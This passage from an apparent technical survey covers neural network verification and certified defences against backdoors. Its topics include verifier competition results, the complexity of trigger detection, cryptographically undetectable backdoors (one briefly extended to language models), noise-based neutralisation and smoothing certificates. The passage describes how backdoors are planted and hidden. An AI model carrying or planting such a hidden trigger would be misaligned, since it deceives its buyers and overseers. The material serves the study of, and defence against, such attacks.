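The proof above depended on recomputing the second unit's range after the split. With the old range of −1.5 to 0.5, the bound in both halves would have stayed at −0.15, even with the best multipliers. Recomputing every range in every case takes a lot of computation in a large network.

Splitting on the second unit, at x = 0.5, avoids this. For x ≤ 0.5, the second unit outputs zero and the first cannot be negative, so the margin is at least 0.1. For x ≥ 0.5, a slope of 1 for the first unit gives a bound of 0.1 + x − (x − 0.5) = 0.6. One split therefore proves the claim without computing a new range for either unit. In larger networks, a poor choice of split can add many cases, so verifiers usually quickly estimate how much each possible split would raise the bound.

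Recent versions of α,β-CROWN also update the ranges with less computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges of units inside the network. On proofs that neural controllers are stable, it reduced the problem size and running time by more than half.

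### Why the search can take so long

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 30 unstable units may need up to 2³⁰ (more than a billion), though good bounds usually settle most branches early. Unlike interval bounds or linear relaxation alone, branch-and-bound is complete, meaning that it settles any claim about a ReLU network given enough time. This is because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed.

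One of the competition's benchmarks shows why exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Its designer turned 100 random logic formulas, each with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, into small ReLU networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies its formula. A verifier that quickly settled every such network would also quickly solve the logic problem 3-SAT, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. α,β-CROWN settled all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in many cases.

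Approximate verification is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee, for every network, to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that exact verification would certify around a picture.

How hard a proof is also depends on how the network represents its function. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it has more unstable units but the same outputs, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

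### The order of the search

Once a problem has been split, the verifier must choose which case to examine next. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, argue that existing verifiers waste time by taking cases in the order they arise. Their method, ABONN, favours the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each undecided case by how many splits produced it and how far its bound lies below zero. After many splits little relaxation error remains, so a bound that is still negative is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. ABONN also examines some less promising cases, using a rule from Monte Carlo tree search.

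In a small example from the paper, the first bound is −2.7 and the two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. ABONN explores the half at −2.65 first and finds a real counterexample there, so it skips two other cases. Across 552 problems, it was up to 15.2 times faster than the verifiers it was compared with on handwritten digits and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Those are the largest speedups, and the method mainly helps with false claims. To prove a true claim, a verifier has to settle every case, and changing the order does not reduce the number of cases. ACT, a verifier that draws partly on this work, finished tenth of 13 in the 2026 competition. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it settled 49 of 200 claims, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN. The two tools differ in many other ways, but a good search order does not make up for weaker bounds.

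### What verifiers can handle

The annual competition gives a fair picture of current verifiers because the organisers run every tool themselves on hardware of equal cost. A tool scores 10 points for settling a claim correctly and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, or 94%, using one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Its results varied a lot between benchmarks:

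| Network | Parameters | Time limit per claim | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
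| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to aircraft, originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 claims, and α,β-CROWN often takes about two seconds per claim.

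The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved most of its 18 claims in less than half a minute each. The three hardest took about 18 minutes each. In some of these claims, the attacker can change only one pixel, which probably leaves most units stable. Eighteen claims are also too few to measure certified accuracy. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but 77 of their 200 claims remained undecided. Transformers combine pixels through multiplications and other nonlinear steps that are harder to bound than ReLU.

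ACT reported proofs of all 200 robustness claims about transformers, most in about a second. That result needs checking, because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find an adversarial example. With few or no false claims left, the benchmark may not expose a verifier that certifies false claims.

In the sentence classifiers, one model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that takes that list as input. A proof covers every list inside a box around known rewordings of the sentence, but not rewordings that fall outside the box. Apart from this limit, 662 of the 1,080 claims were false.

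One of the competition's organisers entered SuperSimple to measure how much branching adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 544 claims in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The two were nearly equal on a malware classifier, with 120 proofs against 121, but far apart on ACAS Xu, with 54 against 139. The overall comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks left out claims that plain CROWN could prove.

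Vibecheck took second place in 2026 and settled 3,108 claims without a recorded error. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of two researchers. Building a competitive verifier now takes much less human work, but all these tools still face the same growth in the number of cases. Randomised smoothing can certify larger photograph classifiers, but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

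### Training networks that are easier to verify

Certified training trains a network to have tight bounds. Adversarial training calculates the loss from the perturbations its search finds, whereas interval-based training calculates it from lower bounds on every margin over the whole ball. This loss is at least as high as the loss under any attack in the ball, so reducing it also reduces the worst case. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, and fewer of its units are unstable.

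Pure interval training restricts the network severely because it penalises wide intervals even where the real margins are safe. A newer method, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. Putting less weight on the interval loss generally allows higher accuracy, but it makes the network harder to verify and leaves more work for branch-and-bound.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained this way. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network:

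| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

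Networks certified at 8/255 classify about 57% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas ordinary training typically gives well over 90%. The best certified accuracy at that limit is 35.5%, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured under attack for adversarial training at almost exactly the same limit.

Because of the verifier's time limit, it is unclear which of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 is more robust. The standard network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 60.3% for the wide one, but the wide network has more than twice as many undecided pictures. If all the undecided pictures are in fact robust, the true robust accuracy is 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 claims reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, which adds up to more than a month of computing without an answer.

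## What would a certificate against backdoors have to prove?

The verifiers described above take a finished network and one picture, and prove that no small change to the picture alters its label. A backdoor attacker may also change the training data, and wants one trigger to work on many pictures. "Certified robustness against backdoors" can therefore mean two things. A training guarantee means a prediction would have been the same if an attacker had altered up to r training examples and added a trigger to the input. A model guarantee means no trigger in a stated class works on most inputs to a finished network.

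### Training guarantees

Let T be a training algorithm that turns a dataset D into a classifier T(D). A training guarantee for a test picture x states that

T(D′)(x + δ) = T(D)(x)

for every dataset D′ that differs from D in at most r examples, and every trigger δ in the stated class. In practice the defender may hold a dataset that is already poisoned and a picture that already carries a trigger. The guarantee still helps, because the clean dataset and the clean picture are then within the same limits of what the defender has. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the defender set separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the changes to the test input.

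The proof has to cover both changes at once. The road-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues shows why:

| Training data | Plain stop sign | Stop sign with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "stop sign" | "stop sign" |
| Poisoned | "stop sign" | "speed limit" |

A certificate against poisoning alone compares the two results for the plain sign, which agree. A certificate against test-time changes to the honest network compares the two results in the first row, which also agree. The error appears only when the attacker makes both changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) names this as the main difficulty in extending randomised smoothing to backdoors, because one certificate has to account for the randomness in training and testing together.

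Methods that provide a training guarantee change the training procedure, for example by adding noise to the data (the subject of the next section). They therefore require the training data and control over training, so someone who buys a finished network cannot use them. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights after training.

### Model guarantees

A model guarantee for a network f states that, for every trigger τ in the class,

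the share of inputs x for which f(x with τ) is the attacker's label is at most p.

The defender needs only the weights and either a sample or a description of the inputs. Pham and Sun's verifier, covered in a later section, searches for this kind of proof. The guarantee holds whether the trigger works because of poisoned data, edited weights or chance.

However, it leaves out attacks that affect only a few inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. This attack needs no trigger, and the affected share of returns could be far below any reasonable p.

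### Small triggers and ordinary certificates

Ordinary robustness certificates already give a limited guarantee about a model. If a verifier has proved that the model's label for x stays the same under every perturbation of size at most ε, then no additive trigger within that size can change the label, because the trigger is one of those perturbations.

The same holds for a whole test set. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the last section had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255, so no trigger that changes each pixel by at most 2/255 can reduce its accuracy on those test pictures below 66.0%.

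This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. The single-pixel trigger from the BadNets experiments, for example, is far outside a ball of radius 2/255. Even for triggers inside the ball, a sample-wise bound can be very pessimistic. For any set of allowed perturbations,

the largest share of pictures that one δ can fool ≤ the share of pictures that at least one δ can fool.

An ordinary certificate bounds the error when each picture gets its own worst-case perturbation, but a backdoor with a fixed trigger must use the same perturbation on every picture. Suppose five of ten pictures can be fooled only by brightening every pixel by ε, and the other five only by darkening every pixel by ε. All ten have an adversarial example, so certified accuracy is zero. But any single perturbation fools at most five, so accuracy under a shared trigger is at least 50%. The gap is larger if 100 pictures each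 have an adversarial perturbation and no two of them share one. Certified accuracy is again zero, but a shared trigger can fool only one picture.

### One trigger for every input

A network is vulnerable everywhere if for every input there is a perturbation that fools it, whereas it has a backdoor if there is one trigger that works for every input. The two definitions differ in the order of "for every" and "there is", and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how this order affects the difficulty of finding a backdoor.

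Wurm considers a patch trigger, which overwrites a fixed set of pixels with values from a finite list, called the alphabet. The problem is to decide whether some pattern of those values makes the network output the target class on every allowed input.

The result uses the complexity classes NP, co-NP and Σ₂ᵖ. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this picture have an adversarial example within ε?" is in NP for ReLU networks, because the example itself is such a proof. Robustness verification asks whether no such example exists, so it is in co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof. In Σ₂ᵖ, one level higher, a "yes" answer still has a short proof, but checking it may require solving a co-NP problem.

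Trigger detection is in Σ₂ᵖ because a proposed trigger is short enough to write down, and checking that it works on every input is an ordinary verification problem. Wurm proves that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, meaning that every problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be translated into it in polynomial time.

The proof starts from a logic problem that was already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given a formula ψ(u, v) of a certain form with yes-or-no variables, is there a choice of u that makes ψ true for every v? Wurm translates it into a trigger problem as follows:

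1. Write the negation of ψ as a list of m clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its up to three conditions holds. Then ψ is true exactly when at least one clause fails.
2. Build a small ReLU network M that counts how many clauses are true. It is exact when every input is 0 or 1. For any other input, M is no higher than it would be after rounding each value to 0 or 1, so intermediate values cannot raise the maximum count.
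3. Give the classifier two scores, M and the constant m − ½. The constant wins exactly when M is below m − ½, so let its class be the target.
4. Let the patch cover the inputs for u, and let its alphabet be 0 and 1.

A trigger works if the constant wins for every v, which happens exactly when at least one clause always fails, so asking whether a trigger works is equivalent to asking the original question about ψ.

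For example, the two clauses could be "u or v" and "u or not v". If u = 0, only one of them can be true, so M is at most 1 and the target class always wins with its constant score of 1.5. The value 0 is therefore a working trigger. If u = 1, both clauses are true, so M is 2 and the target class loses.

The theorem implies that trigger detection is harder than robustness verification in the worst case. If a detector could always decide whether a trigger exists with a polynomial number of calls to a perfect robustness verifier, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, would collapse to a level just above NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that it does. Wurm concludes that a complete detector must search over triggers.

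This worst-case result does not show that real networks are hard to check. α,β-CROWN settled the logic-formula networks in full, though they are also hard in the worst case. Wurm's definition is also stricter than the usual idea of a backdoor, since the trigger must work on every allowed input. A trigger that worked on 99% of pictures would not count, so a "no" answer would not reassure a buyer much. Asking about "most" inputs instead would involve counting them, and Wurm lists the counting versions of these problems as unstudied.

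### Triggers with real-valued pixels

Wurm shows that the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ when the patch can take any real value, but whether this version is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard is an open question.

The proof above fails for real values because the attacker can set a variable to ½. Both "u" and "not u" then count as false, which is impossible when u must be 0 or 1. For example, the single clause "u or not u" is always true, so neither 0 nor 1 works as a trigger: both make M equal to 1, which is above the constant 0.5. But u = ½ makes M equal to 0 and the network outputs the target class, so the real-valued problem has a trigger even though the original has none.

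Each pixel in a stored picture can take only a limited number of values, usually 256 brightness levels. Detectors such as Neural Cleanse search over continuous values because they need gradients. Wurm suggests that this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The effect is probably smaller for photographs than in this example, since rounding a continuous value to the nearest stored level changes it by at most 1/510 of the brightness range. Searching the larger continuous space can cause false alarms but not false certificates, because if no real-valued trigger works, no trigger made of stored values works either.

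### A fixed sample of inputs

The extra level of difficulty disappears if the defender checks a fixed sample instead of every possible input. Suppose the defender chooses K pictures and asks whether a single trigger makes the network output the target label on at least 90% of them. The defender can check a proposed trigger by running the network K times and counting. The question is therefore in NP, and proving that no such trigger exists is in co-NP, like ordinary verification.

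One can think of the problem as K copies of the network side by side, each with its own image but all with the same unknown trigger. Wurm proves a general lemma that covers this case, because the trigger is the only unknown. The lemma also covers real-valued triggers and the requirement that a trigger work on most of the sample, which was a problem in the version with infinitely many inputs.

Checking 100 pictures together can take far more computation than checking one, even though the two problems are in the same complexity class. If each copy of the network has 30 unstable units, one picture requires at most 2³⁰ cases, but 100 pictures together could require 2³⁰⁰⁰. The proof covers only the pictures in the sample, and an attacker who knew them in advance could plant a trigger that fails on exactly those pictures. The defender should therefore draw the sample at random after receiving the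 model, and needs a statistical argument to extend the result to new pictures.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Under Wurm's theorem, backdoors could still be easy to detect in practice. Cryptography sets a different kind of limit, because an attacker can use it to make networks hard to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any application, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

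A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Black-box undetectability means this holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box undetectability means it holds even for algorithms that have the complete weights and training data.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, strengthened one part of this result in July 2026. Their backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power gives a tester only a small advantage. The main theorems are:

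| Result | Networks covered | Testers it defeats | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, 2022 | Any classifier | Efficient testers who can only query the model | One-way functions exist |
| White-box, 2022 | Cosine networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Efficient testers with full access | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box, 2022 | ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random weights | Efficient testers with full access | Sparse PCA is hard |
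| Statistical, 2026 | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and some other restrictions | All testers, up to a small advantage | None for undetectability |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on such functions. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, and many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on them. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few variables and along which noisy data vary more than noise alone would explain.

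The black-box theorem is especially bad for defences that rely on testing. Without the key, even someone who has the backdoored network's weights cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. If the original network had no adversarial examples, the backdoored one still has one near every input, but no efficient attack will find one. In the earlier notation, R_test can be as high as it was for the original network while R is zero.

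In the white-box theorem for cosine networks, the attacking company can tamper with even less. It runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers for the first layer. The backdoor is one fixed pattern, so anyone who has seen a clean input and its altered version can copy it.

Wurm points out that the complexity result and the cryptographic results do not imply each other. Wurm's complexity result is about the hardest networks of any kind, while the cryptographic results are about networks that an attacker can produce. But the cryptographic results depend on unproved assumptions or restricted designs.

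### How far the results reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box results from 2022 apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a pretrained network have no such known distribution. Later researchers used a cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to arbitrary networks and language models, but this tool is still impractical.

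Bogdanov and colleagues also show that, in the cosine construction, anyone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage even though it is undetectable.

The 2026 backdoor gives the owner a different advantage from the 2022 backdoors, which make a small change to the input flip the output. It lets the owner turn any input into a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. For instance, the owner could alter a picture considerably while a matching system still treated it as the original. A robustness certificate proves that the output stays the same under small changes, so it cannot rule out a backdoor designed to keep the output the same.

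The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix with normally distributed entries that reduces n inputs to m numbers, and training never changes it.
- In the remaining layers, small input changes cannot cause very large output changes, and large ones cannot cause very small output changes.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like stored pixel values.

Under these conditions, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The owner's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Only the proof of that advantage relies on the lattice assumption.

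Bogdanov and colleagues tested the design on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a linear classifier on top of the network reached about 89% accuracy. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that a network of this size is undetectable. They leave the exact distance for such cases to future work.

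Bogdanov and colleagues also tried to find the hidden pattern in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The planted pattern gave an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest output found by any of three search algorithms was 0.03. These experiments used a stronger backdoor than the theorem allows, and they acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds at such strengths. They think the backdoor may still be undetectable to efficient testers, but have not proved it.

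### What a buyer can still prove

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their result a roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose that a training algorithm always produces networks without adversarial examples within some radius, and that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for it, with triggers inside that radius. A sound verifier never certifies a prediction of the backdoored network, because every input has an adversarial example nearby. If the verifier runs in polynomial time, it must also fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained networks, even though they are robust, because otherwise its answers could be used to detect the backdoor.

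The argument also works in the opposite direction, which is more encouraging for buyers. If interval bounds, which take polynomial time to compute, regularly certify test images for the networks a training method produces, then that method cannot have a white-box undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified radius. Certified training aims to produce networks that interval bounds can certify. Branch-and-bound can take exponential time, so the argument does not rule out its success.

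A buyer can therefore ask the supplier for a network that a standard verifier can certify, and reject any other. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, because a sound certificate is valid whatever the supplier intended. However, certified training lowers accuracy, and the proof covers only triggers in the stated class.

A buyer who instead wants a training guarantee has to know that the supplier trained the network as agreed. Cryptographic protocols let the supplier prove that it ran a given algorithm correctly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that such a proof must also cover the random numbers, since their white-box backdoors change only those. The buyer could supply the random numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Producing these proofs takes considerably more work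 than the training. The approach also assumes that the buyer knows which algorithm to request, so it does not suit a buyer paying for the supplier's expertise.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless even if nobody can detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

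Further training may not remove a backdoor, no matter how long it continues. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and only a constant-factor increase in size, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves it unchanged. However, a buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it wasn't changing.

Another approach is to add random noise to the input many times and average the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, for models with outputs between −1 and 1, this makes the outputs nearly equal for any two inputs much closer together than the noise level σ, whatever backdoor the original model contains. The averaged model is also nearly as accurate as the original if the true labels vary smoothly. But the defender has to choose σ larger than the size of the trigger, and more noise reduces accuracy. A supplier who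 knows σ can design a backdoor with larger triggers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe another limit of noise. Smoothing can stop small triggers from changing an output, but a malicious supplier can give the wrong label to an entire neighbourhood around a chosen input. The average over that neighbourhood is then stable but still wrong. In the tax example, the model could pass every return that resembles one from a favoured person, with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

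Their own method avoids querying the model near the suspicious input, and builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three queries looks random on its own, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

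For a model whose true labels are close to a linear function of n inputs, the method works in a similar way:

1. Choose two random points that lie on a straight line with the input of interest. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input.
2. Query the model at both points and extend the line through the two answers to predict the label of the input.
3. Repeat with new points and take the median of the predictions.

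The attacker cannot corrupt many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's measured accuracy, so most queries return good answers. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas learning a linear model from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues count a defense as successful if the cleaned model is almost the same as one drawn from a set of harmless models that the defender has chosen independently of the supplier. This definition does not refer to the backdoor. Besides the linear case, they prove results for labels close to a polynomial, and for yes-or-no inputs where the labels depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree. The only thing the proofs assume about the supplier's model is good average accuracy, which the buyer can measure. The other assumptions are about the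 true labels, which the supplier does not control.

Those assumptions are strict. To predict a label to within δ, the basic linear method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/20n on most inputs. For a picture with 784 pixels, the model's error must be nearly 16,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final prediction. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy when the noise in the true labels is harmless, but for polynomials the loss grows quickly with the degree.

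They also discuss a study from the same year by Christiano and co-workers, which models the problem as a game. The attacker chooses the true labelling rule but not the input to be classified, which is random. The defender has the model's weights but no trusted labels. Defence is again possible in some cases and impossible in others.

No such method is known for ordinary image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues report that linear models reach at most about 84% accuracy even on Fashion-MNIST, so the labels are far from linear in the pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that when labels have no structure the defender can use, removing a backdoor this way is no easier than learning a new model from scratch.

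## Does adding noise to the training data give a guarantee?

Noise in the training data gives a guarantee if the defender trains many models, each on a differently noised copy of the data, and takes a majority vote. The proof extends randomised smoothing, a method that protects single pictures from adversarial examples, to the whole training set. So far, the proof has only ruled out attacks weaker than those in the BadNets experiments, because the noise has to outweigh all the attacker's changes to the dataset.

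### A majority vote over noisy copies

Let h be an ordinary classifier and x a picture. Randomised smoothing turns h into a new classifier g. It adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, repeats this many times, and predicts the class that h outputs most often. Let p_A be the probability that h outputs this class for a random noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction of g then stays the same under every perturbation whose Euclidean norm is less than

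R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula holds because an attacker who adds δ to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The worst case is the classifier that loses the most votes from this shift, among all those with the observed vote shares. With two classes, this classifier splits the space of pictures along a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its vote share for the winning class falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which reaches 50% in the example when ‖δ‖ is 0.64. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, shows that no classifier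 with the same vote shares loses more. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved this bound for normal noise and showed that it is tight, so no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

The proof treats h as a black box, so it holds for a network of any size. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the defender runs h on N noisy copies and uses the counts to calculate a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B, usually with an error probability of 0.1%. Even if h gives all 1,000 of 1,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to classify.

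A network trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly, so smoothing normally requires training a new network from scratch. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid this. In both cases, the certificate applies to the model only after training, so an attacker who poisons the training of h can shrink the radius in advance, as a later section describes.

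### Training and prediction as one function

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) covers backdoors by treating training and prediction as a single function. Its input is a list of every training pixel, every training label and every pixel of the test picture, and its output is the predicted label. The smoothing proof applies to any function, including this one. The defender adds noise to the whole list, trains a model on the noisy data, classifies the noisy test picture, and repeats the process.

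Wang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of entries (pixels or labels) it changes. Their noise leaves each entry alone with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with another value. They tested the method on MNIST 1/7, the ones and sevens from the MNIST handwritten digits, with every pixel set to black or white. They used 100 training pictures, 1,000 test pictures and 10,000 small networks. Certified accuracy was 36% against an attacker who changes at most two entries.

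This budget is very small. The list has 79,284 entries, and even the simplest BadNets attack changes three of them: a pixel and a label in one training example, and a pixel in the test picture. The certified accuracy is also worse than it may look, because a classifier that always answers "one", whatever its training data, would be right on about half of these test pictures, and no attack could change its answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness.

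Much of the difficulty comes from the large majorities required. At this noise level, a certificate against two changed entries requires about 99.4% of the votes, and a certificate against three requires more than 99.9%.

### RAB

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, use normal noise instead and measure the attack by its Euclidean norm. If the attacker adds δ₁ to one training picture, δ₂ to another and so on up to δᵣ, the norm of the whole change is

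√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²).

If the same trigger δ is added to r pictures, the total norm is √r × ‖δ‖. A trigger of norm 0.1 in 40 pictures has a total norm of √40 × 0.1, or about 0.63, which is just inside the radius of 0.64 calculated above. In 50 pictures the total is about 0.71, which is outside the radius, so the certificate no longer applies.

The sum grows quickly for realistic attacks. The single bright pixel in the BadNets experiments has a norm of nearly 1. Stamping it on 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training pictures gives a total norm of about 77. Even if 1,000 models voted unanimously, the guarantee would cover this attack only if σ were about 31 times the full brightness range, and no network could learn anything from pictures that noisy.

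Weber and colleagues tested much fainter triggers, all of norm 0.1: a single pixel, four pixels, and a fixed noise pattern over the whole picture. They started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 60 pictures from MNIST, 50 from CIFAR-10, and 1% of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ranges below cover the three triggers:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
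| Models trained | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Noise level σ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7–92.9% | 59.4–60.5% | 93.0–94.8% |
| Clean accuracy, RAB | 92.6% | 56.7–56.8% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Accuracy under attack, RAB | 39.6–41.2% | 42.8–42.9% | 29.9–38.6% |
| Certified accuracy, RAB | 23.1–24.1% | 24.1–24.5% | 9.2–15.9% |

The last two rows cover only test pictures on which the attack had fooled an ordinarily trained network, so they are not comparable with certified accuracy over a whole test set. The results are also limited because the triggers are faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern of norm 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 0.002, which is half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

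Activation clustering, an empirical defence described earlier, did better than RAB under attack on MNIST (57–64%) and worse on CIFAR-10 (27–31%), but it gives no proof of robustness.

The models were trained on noisy pictures, so a clean test picture differs from their training data, but adding fresh noise to it would weaken the bound. Weber and colleagues instead compute one fixed noise pattern for each model from a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its weights file, and add that pattern to every test picture. Because the pattern depends only on the trained model, it counts as part of the prediction step in the proof. On ImageNette, adding the fixed pattern raised certified accuracy at small radii from around 20% to around 80%.

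They also avoid sampling for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote of the most similar training examples. Computing the exact vote shares takes 2.5 seconds per input. On a table of word counts from spam emails, the method certified 33–42% of the inputs that had fooled an ordinary classifier, but on pictures it certified less than 2%.

The RAB certificate is narrower than its name suggests. It guarantees that the prediction for a triggered picture is the same whether or not the models' training pictures carry the trigger. The training labels are the same in both cases, including any that the attacker changed. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to 40 training pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The certificate shows that the stickers in the training data did not change the prediction. If the 40 wrong labels are enough on their own to make the models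 misclassify stop signs, the certificate still holds and the prediction is still wrong. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover label flipping.

### Bagging

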